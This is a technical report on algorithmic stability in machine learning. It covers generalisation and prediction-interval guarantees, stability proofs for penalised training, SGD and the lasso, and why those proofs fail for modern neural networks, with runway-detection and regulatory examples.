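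In ordinary classification, choosing the candidate with the lowest training loss works for every learnable problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a problem in the general setting where this strategy fails. The task is to locate the centre of a distribution of points, but about half of each training point's coordinates are hidden at random. With m training points and more than 2ᵐ coordinates, there is a more than 63% chance that at least one coordinate is hidden in every training point. A candidate centre that is badly wrong in that coordinate alone has a training loss of zero and an expected loss of 1/2, while the best candidate's expected loss is zero. Adding a suitable penalty for distance from the origin makes the choice stable, and the problem can then be learned.

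Their general theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if there is a stable algorithm whose training loss approaches the lowest possible as the data grow. Stability here means that the average effect of replacing one example is small for every training set and test point. These two properties are enough for learnability because the training loss gets close to the minimum, and stability keeps the loss on new data close to the training loss.

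The proof of the converse takes any algorithm that learns and gives it only √m of the m examples. With 10,000 examples, the algorithm uses 100, so replacing a randomly chosen example has only a 1% chance of affecting the model. The modified algorithm still learns, though more slowly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that its training loss must also approach the minimum.

The theorem does not imply that every successful algorithm is stable. In one counterexample, the candidates are finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if a number belongs to the chosen set and 0 otherwise. The algorithm returns its training set, or the empty set if the data contain duplicates. When the numbers come from a continuous distribution, its loss is 1 on every training example but zero on new numbers, which is the best possible. Evidence of instability is therefore a reason for concern about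 a model but not proof that the model is bad.

### Prediction intervals and replication

Besides bounding average loss, stability can justify a margin of error around individual predictions. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a runway, and its developer wants an interval that contains the true distance 90% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the jackknife method for this. For each training example, the developer trains a model on all the other examples and records the size of its error on the one left out. The 90th percentile of these errors becomes the margin on either side of the full model's prediction.

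The errors come from models trained on m − 1 examples, whereas the interval surrounds the prediction of a model trained on m. Without stability, these models may make very different predictions. For example, an algorithm might predict sensibly when trained on an odd number of examples but always predict ten thousand kilometres when trained on an even number. With 100 examples, all the leave-one-out errors would be small, but the interval would never contain the true distance. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) notes that such failures are possible in principle.

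(ε, δ)-stability with small δ rules them out. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proved that if removing one example rarely moves a prediction by more than ε, then widening the jackknife interval by ε at each end brings its coverage close to the target. The jackknife+, a variant that uses the leave-one-out models' predictions at the new input, has a weaker guarantee that holds for any algorithm, stable or not. Its nominal 90% interval covers the true value at least 80% of the time.

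These percentages are averages over training sets, so the guarantee could still fail for the one a developer has. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) uses stability to extend the guarantee to that particular training set.

Stability also affects whether a second team, with its own data, would get the same result. Suppose that each team trains on m examples, that replacing one of them moves the prediction at a given input by at most β, and that training involves no randomness. Steele's inequality, one of the tools Bousquet and Elisseeff include, then implies that the root-mean-square difference between the two teams' predictions at that input is at most β√m. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.0001, this is 0.01.

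But if β is 1/√m, or 0.01, the limit is 1, and predictions between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that anyway. Stability of this order is enough for the sharper generalisation bounds, but it does not make predictions replicable. Suppose an algorithm counts heads and tails in 10,000 coin tosses and predicts 0.5 plus (heads − tails)/400, cut off at 0 and 1. Changing one toss moves the prediction by at most 0.005, yet two teams with separate tosses would get predictions more than 0.3 apart about 40% of the time.

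*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) groups formal definitions of replicability with differential privacy, because both compare the probability distributions of an algorithm's outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

### What stability costs in accuracy

Stability-based generalisation bounds limit the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss on new data, but both losses may be high. For example, an algorithm is perfectly stable if, whatever its training data, it returns a runway detector that always answers "no runway". The detector's training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new images, but the detector is useless because it misses every runway.

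Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much accuracy an estimator must lose to reach a required level of stability. They score each estimator by its mean squared error under the least favourable distribution, then find the lowest score that any sufficiently stable estimator can achieve. Under their worst-case constraint, replacing any example in any data set may move the estimate by at most β. Their average-case constraint also covers every data set, but it limits the average movement across the choice of which example to replace.

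The worst-case lower bound follows from comparing two data sets. Suppose we want to estimate a mean from 100 numbers between −1 and 1. One data set is all −1s and the other is all 1s, so the true means are 2 apart. If β is 0.01, changing all 100 numbers moves the estimate by at most 1. The errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and its square is at least 0.25.

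No estimator can do better than 0.25, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that one achieves it. For m numbers between −1 and 1, the lowest possible worst-case mean squared error is the larger of (1 − mβ/2)² and 1/(√m + 1)², as long as β is at most 2/m. With 100 numbers this gives:

| Largest allowed effect of one replacement (β) | Best estimate | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.91 × sample mean | 0.008 |
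| 0.015 | 0.75 × sample mean | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 × sample mean | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 × sample mean | 0.56 |
| 0 | always 0 | 1 |

The ordinary sample mean has a β of 0.02, so stability at that level costs nothing. Halving β raises the error thirtyfold.

For this problem, average-case stability is only slightly easier to achieve. The sample mean meets the average-case constraint at 0.01 instead of 0.02, because in any data set at least about half of the possible swaps exchange numbers that are no more than 1 apart on average. Below 0.01, accuracy again drops quickly.

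The two constraints differ much more if the data have no fixed range. Suppose a developer knows only that the numbers' mean square is at most r². A single extreme value can then move the sample mean by any amount, so a worst-case stable estimator has to discard large values, which biases the result. For such an estimator to be as accurate as one without a stability constraint, β must be of order r/√m. Average-case stability allows the same accuracy with a β of order r/m, which is about a hundred times smaller for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. If the mean could be any number, neither kind of stability allows a finite worst-case error.

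These results concern means and smooth curves, so they give an applicant no threshold to use under LM-11. But they show that a regulator should be wary of demanding as much stability as possible. An algorithm that learns from its data must return different models for sufficiently different data, and a strict enough limit on β prevents that.

### Why a stable algorithm can still be unsafe

Suppose the people labelling runway images follow an instruction that wrongly counts closed runways, marked with large crosses, as usable for landing. Every detector that a stable algorithm produces from these images may classify closed runways as usable.

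Stability can even make such a fault harder to repair. Replacing k examples one after another changes the loss at any input by at most kβ, whether the replacements introduce labelling errors or correct them. If β is 1/100,000 and an engineer corrects 50 labels, the loss on an image of a closed runway falls by at most 0.0005.

The generalisation bounds can also miss rare faults. If a model fails every time in a condition that makes up 0.1% of flights, these failures add only 0.001 to its average error rate. Even the bound of 0.008, which required a million examples and very strong stability, is too loose to rule out such a fault. A developer who cares about the condition needs to test the model separately in that condition.

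A bound covers only the loss that the developer chose to measure. A detector's right-or-wrong loss, for example, treats a false alarm and a missed obstacle as equally bad. Alabdulmohsin's *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* partly overcomes this limitation by defining stability in terms of how much the model reveals about a randomly chosen training example. An algorithm is stable in this sense if and only if its average generalisation gap becomes small for all loss functions between 0 and 1 that depend only on the model and the example. A developer could therefore define a new loss for missed obstacles after training, and the average of that loss on the training data would still be a good guide to its expected value on new data. But someone would first have to think of the hazard and calculate the loss.

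None of these guarantees carries over to changed conditions. The replace-one identity depends on step 3, which exchanges a training example with a new one and is valid only if both come from the same distribution. If an airline installs a different camera, the new images come from another distribution. Uniform stability still implies that models trained on neighbouring data sets have similar losses on those images, because it covers every possible test point. But it does not connect those losses to the training loss, so all the models may fail on the new images, and retraining on slightly different samples of the old images would not reveal the problem.

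## For which training algorithms has stability been proved?

Researchers have proved uniform stability for several algorithms, including support vector machines, ridge regression, and logistic regression trained by SGD. In all of these, the loss is a convex function of the model's weights, which is not true of neural networks in general. Convexity alone does not guarantee uniform stability. The lasso, a widely used method for selecting variables, has a convex training problem but is not uniformly stable.

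### Training with a penalty on large weights

Let w be the list of a model's weights and ℓ(w, z) its loss on example z. Many methods choose the w that minimises

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

which is the average loss on the n training examples plus a penalty on large weights. Here ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and the developer chooses λ.

The proof of stability assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz and convex. A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss on any example by at most Ld. It is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function of two weights looks like a bowl or a valley, with no separate dips.

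A convex function can be flat at its minimum, so that many different weights are equally good. Changing one example can then tilt the flat region slightly and move the lowest point from one end to the other. The penalty prevents this by making F_S strongly convex, which means that at a distance d from its lowest point, F_S is at least (λ/2)d² above its minimum. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) defines a function as λ-strongly convex if subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² from it leaves a convex function. F_S meets this definition because subtracting the penalty leaves the average loss, which is convex.

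Let S and S′ be neighbouring data sets, with z in S where S′ has z′. Let w minimise F_S, let w′ minimise F_S′, and let d be the distance between w and w′.

1. By strong convexity, F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)d² and F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)d².
2. Add the two inequalities. The penalties and the n − 1 shared examples cancel, which leaves (1/n)[ℓ(w′, z) − ℓ(w, z)] + (1/n)[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)] ≥ λd².
3. Each square bracket is at most Ld, because the loss is L-Lipschitz. So 2Ld/n ≥ λd².
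4. Divide by λd to get d ≤ 2L/(λn). (If d is zero, there is nothing to prove.)

The loss at any test point therefore changes by at most L times this distance, or 2L²/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 2/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.02.

The 2002 result of Bousquet and Elisseeff for support vector machines is of this kind. Feldman and Vondrák state the theorem for strongly convex losses with a constant of 4 and credit it to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The constant of 2 is the best possible. If each example is a number z between −L and L and the loss is −zw, the minimiser is the mean of the examples divided by λ, so changing one example from L to −L moves the minimiser by exactly 2L/(λn).

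A support vector machine computes a score from the input x by multiplying each input value by its weight and adding the results, and the sign of the score gives the answer. The hinge loss is zero if the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. If every input has length at most 1, then L = 1, and replacing one training example in the example above changes any score by at most 0.02. The answer can therefore change only for inputs whose score is within 0.02 of zero.

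An applicant under LM-11 could calculate this guarantee from L, λ and n without retraining. But the guarantee becomes weak if many examples are wrong. Correcting 50 labels could move a score by up to 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is enough to move an input from a comfortable margin to the decision boundary.

A larger λ gives a tighter stability bound but restricts the model. If the average loss is 1 when all the weights are zero, as it is for the hinge loss, the penalty at the minimum cannot exceed 1, so the weights have length at most √(2/λ). This limit is about 14 for λ = 0.01 and 1.4 for λ = 1. Raising λ to 1 reduces the stability bound to 0.0002, but then no score can exceed 1.4. The model may therefore be unable to fit the data well.

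Some losses are strongly convex without a penalty. In *Algorithmic Stability*, Zhang estimates the mean of n vectors of length at most B, using half the squared distance as the loss. With the penalty weighted by λ, the best estimate is the sample mean divided by 1 + λ, and its uniform stability is at most 6B²/((1 + λ)n). This bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/n without the penalty (λ = 0).

A computer usually stops slightly short of the exact minimum. If F_S is within ε of its minimum, strong convexity puts the weights within √(2ε/λ) of the minimiser. In the example, stopping within 0.0000005 of the minimum adds 0.01 to the bound for each of the two runs, which doubles it to 0.04. Feldman and Vondrák say a tolerance of 1/n is sufficient, but by this argument that tolerance would add 0.14 per run.

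### Stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses

The proof for penalised training assumes that training reaches the minimum, or gets very close to it. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) instead analysed the training steps. Their bound holds wherever training stops and does not require a penalty.

At step t, SGD picks a training example zᵢ and updates the weights to

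w − η_t ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ),

where η_t is the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is at most L if the loss is L-Lipschitz. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the loss is convex and s-smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most sd. A smooth loss has no kinks. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, L is 1 and s is 1/4.

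If two copies of SGD run on S and S′ from the same starting weights and with the same random order, they stay identical until they reach the position where the data sets differ. At any step, the chance of picking that position is 1/n. When that happens, each copy moves by at most η_t L, so the distance between them grows by at most 2η_t L.

At every other step, both copies use the same example. Their weights may already differ, so their gradients may differ too, but a shared update never pushes them further apart. To see why, let the weights be v and w, with gradients g and h on the shared example. After a step of size η, the squared distance between the copies is

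‖v − w‖² − 2η(g − h)·(v − w) + η²‖g − h‖².

For a convex, s-smooth loss, a standard inequality states that (g − h)·(v − w) is at least ‖g − h‖²/s. The new squared distance is therefore at most

‖v − w‖² − η(2/s − η)‖g − h‖²,

which is no larger than the old one as long as η is at most 2/s. With the loss sw²/2, for example, each update multiplies w by 1 − ηs. This factor lies between −1 and 1 for such step sizes, so the distance between two values of w cannot grow.

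The expected distance thus grows by at most 2η_t L/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the bound on the change in loss at any test point:

β ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, the step sizes in one pass through the data add up to 100, so the bound is 0.02. Ten passes raise it to 0.2 and a hundred passes to 2. If the step size is instead 1/t at step t, the step sizes over a million steps add up to only about 14.4, and the bound is 0.003. But such small steps may leave the model far from a good fit.

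The bound holds for every data set and test point, but only on average over random seeds. If SGD picks examples independently at random, then with some seeds it may pick the changed example much more often than usual. If it goes through a shuffled list instead, it uses the changed example exactly once per pass, so with a constant step size the bound holds for every seed.

Longer training does not have to make the model less stable if the developer reduces the step size. Hardt and colleagues balance the stability bound against a standard bound on how close SGD gets to the lowest training loss. They use the average of the weights over the whole run, which halves the stability bound. If n is 10,000, L is 1 and the starting weights are within a distance of 1 of the minimiser, one pass with a step size of about 0.006 gives an expected loss on new data at most 0.017 above the expected minimum training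 loss. A hundred passes with a step size of about 0.00007 lower the bound to 0.014.

A penalty that makes the loss strongly convex keeps the stability bound from growing with the number of training steps. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and smooth, and the constant step size η is small enough, each update on a shared example multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most 1 − ηγ. The changed example adds at most 2ηL/n per step on average. At a distance of 2L/(γn), the shrinkage cancels this growth, so the expected distance never exceeds that value. The stability bound is therefore 2L²/(γn) after any number of steps. It has the same form as the bound for the exact minimiser, but L must now cover the slope of the penalty too.

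Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Squared error, for instance, is not L-Lipschitz unless the weights and data are bounded, because its slope grows with the error. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes the Lipschitz assumption by bounding the average distance between the two sets of weights. The bound depends on the models' losses during training, so it is tighter when the model fits the data well.

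Many developers also add momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and often speeds up training. Hardt and colleagues suspected that it might make SGD less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) proves that for smooth convex losses, momentum weakens the on-average guarantee by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), where ρ is the share carried over. This expression is about 32 for ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 for ρ = 0.99.

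Worst-case stability can be much worse for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, in which the share of the previous step carried over rises towards 1 during training. Lei and colleagues recount an earlier result by Attia and Koren that, on some convex problems, the effect of changing a single example grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. An applicant therefore can't assume that a proof for plain SGD covers a faster variant.

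### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss is convex but not smooth, because its slope jumps where the score reaches the required margin. The proof for the exact penalised minimiser still holds, since it never uses smoothness, but in SGD a shared update can push two copies apart. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.01, copies at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

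Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much damage this can do. Convexity still ensures that the two gradients don't pull the copies directly apart, so a shared update adds at most 4L²η² to the squared distance. After T steps, these additions amount to a distance of at most 2Lη√T. Including the effect of the changed example, the bound on the change in loss for a constant step size is

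β ≤ 2L²(η√T + 2ηT/n).

The bound for smooth losses is 2L²ηT/n. For one pass through the data, the extra term is √n times as large as this bound. With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 2.04. Bassily and colleagues keep the weights inside a ball. If its radius is 1, no two sets of weights can be more than 2 apart, so a bound of 2.04 is vacuous.

A better proof could not lower this bound much, because Bassily and colleagues constructed neighbouring data sets on which the distance reaches the order of η√T, provided the model has enough weights (10,000 in this example). On one data set the weights stay at zero throughout training. The other differs by a single example, which moves the weights very slightly, and after that nearly every step moves them along a new axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, T steps of length η at right angles to one another end at a distance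 of η√T from the starting point.

To restore the guarantee, the developer can take far more steps, each much smaller. With n² steps and a step size of 1/(4n^1.5), the bound in this example falls to 0.015, and the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times 1/√n. But with 10,000 examples, n² steps means 10,000 passes through the data. Bassily and colleagues concede that this is impractical for large data sets and show that their bounds cannot give the same accuracy with substantially fewer steps.

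Researchers had long known, from arguments that don't involve stability, that one pass with the ordinary step size of 0.01 is enough to reach the same order of accuracy. So a training run can have a near-optimal accuracy guarantee but no useful stability guarantee.

### Why the lasso is unstable

The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the sum of their squares. This tends to produce sparse models, in which many weights are exactly zero. Engineers like sparse models because they are easier to inspect and need fewer inputs.

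Suppose a model has two redundant sensors as inputs. In all 100 training examples, both sensors read 1 and the correct output is 1. The lasso minimises half the sum of squared errors plus 10(|w₁| + |w₂|). This training problem is convex, but it has many solutions. The best total weight is 0.9, and weights of 0.9 and 0, 0 and 0.9, or 0.45 and 0.45 are equally good.

If we add one example in which only sensor 2 reads 1 and the correct output is 0, the lasso can fit it perfectly by putting all the weight on sensor 1. This doesn't increase the penalty or the error on the other examples, so the weights become 0.9 and 0. If only sensor 1 reads 1 in the added example instead, the weights become 0 and 0.9. Replacing that one example therefore changes the prediction from 0.9 to 0 for any input where only sensor 1 reads 1. The change is just as large with a million ordinary examples if the penalty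 coefficient grows in proportion to their number.

Both models predict 0.9 when the sensors agree, so a test set recorded with working sensors would show no difference between them. Their predictions differ only when a sensor fails, which is when the choice of sensor matters most.

On the same data, ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, instead splits the weight almost evenly between the sensors. With a penalty of 5(w₁² + w₂²), one sensor gets about 0.50 and the other 0.45. Replacing the odd example swaps these weights, so the prediction changes by only 0.045. With 10,000 ordinary examples and a penalty scaled in proportion, the change is about 0.0005.

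*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses duplicated features to prove that the lasso's uniform stability is no better than its largest possible error on an input whose correct output is 0. That error does not shrink as the data grow. The proof starts with the training set and test input that produce this error. It then copies every feature and adds one training example with output 0, which has the test input's values in the second set of features and zeros in the first. With that example in the training set, the lasso can put all its weight on the first set and predict the example perfectly. Without it, a solution that puts all the weight on the second set is equally good, and that solution makes the largest possible error on the deleted example.

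This proof relies on the lasso picking an unfavourable solution when several are tied. A fixed rule for breaking ties would not remove the instability, because in the two-sensor example each data set has only one best solution and the prediction still jumps by 0.9.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extended the conclusion from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general. A sparse method has to drop redundant features, and when two features are nearly interchangeable, a single training example can determine which one it drops. To be stable, the method would have to share the weight between them, and then it would not be sparse.

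The result concerns the worst case, and a lasso model with clearly distinct features may change very little in practice. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors* (2010) gives the lasso as an example of an algorithm that meets weaker definitions of stability. For methods that choose the best k features, *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) still obtains generalisation bounds in two ways, either by proving stability separately for each possible set of k features and then combining the results, or by adding a squared penalty.

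Adding a squared penalty to the lasso also makes its training problem strongly convex, so the bound of 2L²/(λn) applies again if the data are bounded. But the combined method gives identical features equal weight, so it no longer drops the redundant sensor.

### What the proofs cover

The table uses the notation above, with T for the number of steps and γ for the strength of convexity. It leaves out the much weaker bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for SGD on non-convex losses. It also leaves out methods that a developer can add to an existing algorithm, such as bagging and privacy noise.

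| Learner | Main assumptions | Type of stability | Bound or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, absolute error | Numbers between 0 and 1 | Uniform | 1/n |
| k-nearest-neighbour classifier | Independent examples from one distribution | On-average, for deletion | k/n |
| Exact minimiser with penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² | Convex, L-Lipschitz loss | Uniform | 2L²/(λn) |
| SGD | Convex, L-Lipschitz, s-smooth loss; step sizes at most 2/s | Uniform, averaged over seeds | (2L²/n) × sum of step sizes |
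| SGD, any number of steps | γ-strongly convex, s-smooth loss; weights kept in a bounded region; constant step size at most 1/s | Uniform, averaged over seeds | 2L²/(γn) |
| SGD with kinks in the loss | Convex, L-Lipschitz loss; constant step size η | Uniform, averaged over seeds | 2L²(η√T + 2ηT/n) |
| SGD with momentum ρ | Convex, smooth, non-negative loss | On-average distance between weights | Plain SGD's bound times a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2) |
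| Lasso | Data may contain duplicated features | Not uniformly stable | Does not shrink as n grows |

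## Why do the proofs not cover modern neural networks?

Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, which rules out uniform stability whatever the training method. Their losses are also not convex, so two training runs that differ in one example may drift apart. Researchers published several weaker guarantees in 2025 and 2026, but these rest on assumptions that are hard to check for a large network.

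### Fitting every label

Suppose a learning algorithm interpolates, that is, it fits every example in every training set. If one training set labels a photograph of a runway "usable" and a neighbouring set labels the same photograph "closed", the two models give opposite answers, so the right-or-wrong loss on that photograph changes by 1, the largest possible amount. More data does not help, because the same change can occur with a training set of any size.

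Measuring the change in a score instead, as Bousquet and Elisseeff do for yes-or-no classifiers, also fails here. If the network exactly fits a score of 1 for "usable" and −1 for "closed", changing a training example's label moves its score by 2. Averaging over random seeds makes no difference, because the network fits the label with every seed. A support vector machine avoids this problem only because its penalty stops it from fitting every label exactly.

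Real networks come close to interpolating. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. With the true labels, it reached 100% on the training images and 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, even though the training settings had not been adjusted for the task. It still fitted about 90% with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched on. Of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, only AlexNet failed to fit random labels when training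 included a penalty on large weights.

These results give a lower bound on β, because the expected generalisation gap is at most β. With random labels, the expected gap equals the training accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, which is 90 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network and 95 for the ImageNet network. If these runs were typical, β is at least about 0.90 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Uniform stability covers every possible labelling, so the same bound applies when the CIFAR-10 network trains on true labels, even though its actual gap there was 14 points.

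Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had published their stability bounds for SGD a year earlier. In their 2021 textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, they concluded that uniform stability cannot explain why large networks generalise, though a weaker notion of stability that depends on the data might.

A learning algorithm can fit every training example and still be stable on average. One-nearest-neighbour classification is an example, because each label affects predictions only in a small region. Whether a neural network is stable on average therefore depends on how far the effect of one label spreads.

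### Memorising rare cases

A developer could try to restore stability by preventing the network from fitting isolated examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this can make the model less accurate. He measures how strongly an algorithm memorises the label yᵢ of a training example xᵢ by

P[A(S) answers yᵢ at xᵢ] − P[A(S without example i) answers yᵢ at xᵢ],

where the probabilities are over random seeds. If the model gets an image right 95% of the time when the image is in the training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the memorisation score is 0.85. This is the algorithm's instability at the deleted example itself. Averaged over examples and training sets, it equals the generalisation gap, apart from a usually negligible difference between training on n and on n − 1 examples.

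Feldman models the data as a mixture of many kinds of case, a few common and most rare. Some kinds appear only once in the training set. Such an example may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may represent a kind that makes up about 1/n of all future cases. The algorithm can't distinguish these possibilities from a single example. If it ignores all such examples, it will make errors on the kinds that do recur.

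His numerical illustration uses 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of them adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error rate. If there are ten equally common labels, an algorithm that guesses the labels of these 8,500 examples gets about 7,650 wrong. This raises its expected error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of 15%.

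The illustration assumes that the other examples provide no information about the label of a kind seen only once. With real images, they often provide some. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore looked for memorisation in real data by training 2,000 ImageNet models, each on a random 70% of the images. They estimated that about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost when the same number were removed at random.

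Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, for which removing a single training image lowered the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large. The training image usually looked like the test image it affected. The models were trained on 70% of the data, so the effects might be smaller with the full set, which may contain more images similar to each test image.

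A runway detector might depend on a single training photograph to recognise grass strips. If that photograph is mislabelled, the detector may get all grass strips wrong. Limiting the influence of each example would protect against a bad label but would also stop the detector from learning from a good one. Collecting more photographs of grass strips should help, according to Feldman's argument, because each label then becomes predictable from the others and the algorithm no longer needs to memorise it.

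It is uncertain how widely the theory applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports supporting experiments on language as well as images, but warns that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical data sets and that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

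### Why two training runs may drift apart

A network that stops training before it interpolates avoids the first argument, but its loss is still not convex. Hardt and colleagues did prove a bound for this case. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that is L-Lipschitz and s-smooth, and step sizes that never increase and are at most c/t at step t. After T steps,

β ≤ (1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) × T^(sc/(sc+1)).

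As in the convex proof, they compare two copies of SGD that use the same random order on neighbouring data sets:

1. The copies are identical until SGD first picks the changed example. The chance that this happens in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and if it does, the loss still changes by at most 1.
2. After that, an update on a shared example can push the copies apart. Their gradients differ by at most s times the distance between them, so an update with step size η_t multiplies the distance by at most 1 + sη_t.
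3. If η_t is at most c/t, these factors shrink towards 1, and their product from step t₀ to step T is at most about (T/t₀)^(sc).
4. The changed example adds at most 2Lη_t/n to the distance per step, on average. Adding everything up gives a bound of t₀/n + 2L²/(s(n − 1)) × (T/t₀)^(sc), and choosing t₀ to make this small gives the result.

The bound is very sensitive to c. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network with 18,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and estimated L as 79 and s as 1,692 from the largest values that occurred during training. With these estimates and 60,000 examples, the bound at c = 0.001 is about 0.07 after one pass through the data and 1.2 after a hundred. At c = 0.01, it is 0.75 after one pass and vacuous after two.

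The network hardly trains when c is small. With c = 0.001, the step size at the end of the first pass is one sixty-millionth, and the step sizes in the next 99 passes add up to less than half the total for the first pass. Developers normally use much larger steps for most of training. A decade later, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) still gives the same formula in its review of stability bounds for non-convex losses.

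### Constant step sizes and high curvature

If the step size stays at η, the factors no longer shrink, and k shared updates can multiply the distance by up to (1 + sη)^k. The distance can grow this fast where the loss curves downwards. Near the top of a hill where the loss is −sw²/2, each update multiplies w by exactly 1 + sη, so the distance between two copies on opposite sides of the peak grows by the same factor.

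Experiments show how large sη can be. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for each update. They tracked the sharpness, the largest upward curvature of the training loss in any direction. The sharpness rose to 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The training loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

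Because the training loss is an average over examples, s must be at least as large as the sharpness of that loss. So sη is at least about 2, and the factor 1 + sη is at least about 3. After 19 steps at that rate, a difference of one billionth between two sets of weights could grow to more than 1.

A smaller constant step size doesn't solve the problem. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size η from 0.01 to about 0.0067 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new, higher value of 2/η. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a standard image network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6 to 2,228, so keeping it under 2/η throughout training would require η to be below 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues call such step sizes completely unreasonable for practical training.

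The factor of 3 is a worst-case bound, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure how far apart two runs drift. An update could reach that bound only if the loss curved downwards as strongly as 2/η, but sharpness measures upward curvature. Where the upward curvature is a, an update multiplies the gap between two copies in that direction by 1 − ηa. If a is exactly 2/η, this is −1, so the copies swap sides and stay equally far apart. If a is 1% higher, the gap grows by 2% per step. The proof's failure to establish stability therefore does not show that training is unstable.

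SGD also behaves differently from full-batch gradient descent. Its sharpness depends on the step size and the number of examples in each update and does not settle at a fixed value, so the factor of 3 does not carry over directly. Researchers are still developing a theory of the full-batch case, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

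### Bounds that depend on the data

Kuzborskij and Lampert replaced uniform stability with a form of on-average stability, which averages over training sets and new examples from the data distribution. A deliberately reversed label has almost no effect on this average, so the interpolation argument doesn't apply. The definition also allows a better bound for non-convex losses, which replaces the worst-case smoothness s with a number that depends mainly on the loss and average curvature at the starting weights and on the noise in the gradients.

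On the digit network, the new bound was about a tenth of the old one, and even lower when training started from partly trained weights. But this comparison is not a guarantee, because the theorem covers at most one pass through the data and limits c. With the estimated s and 60,000 steps, c can be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the experiment used 0.001.

A developer also can't calculate the bound before training, because it includes the final model's expected loss on new data, which a generalisation bound is supposed to help predict. Another version uses the expected loss at the starting weights instead, which Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated from validation data. But that version also depends on L and s, which they estimated during training. Once training is over, a developer with good validation data can measure the generalisation gap directly.

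Measuring the generalisation gap would give the same information about stability, because their form of on-average stability equals the expected gap by the replace-one identity. This form of stability does not limit how much individual predictions change. Zhang and colleagues had already observed that the weakest notion of stability is equivalent to generalisation and difficult to use.

### Trying the bounds on aviation networks

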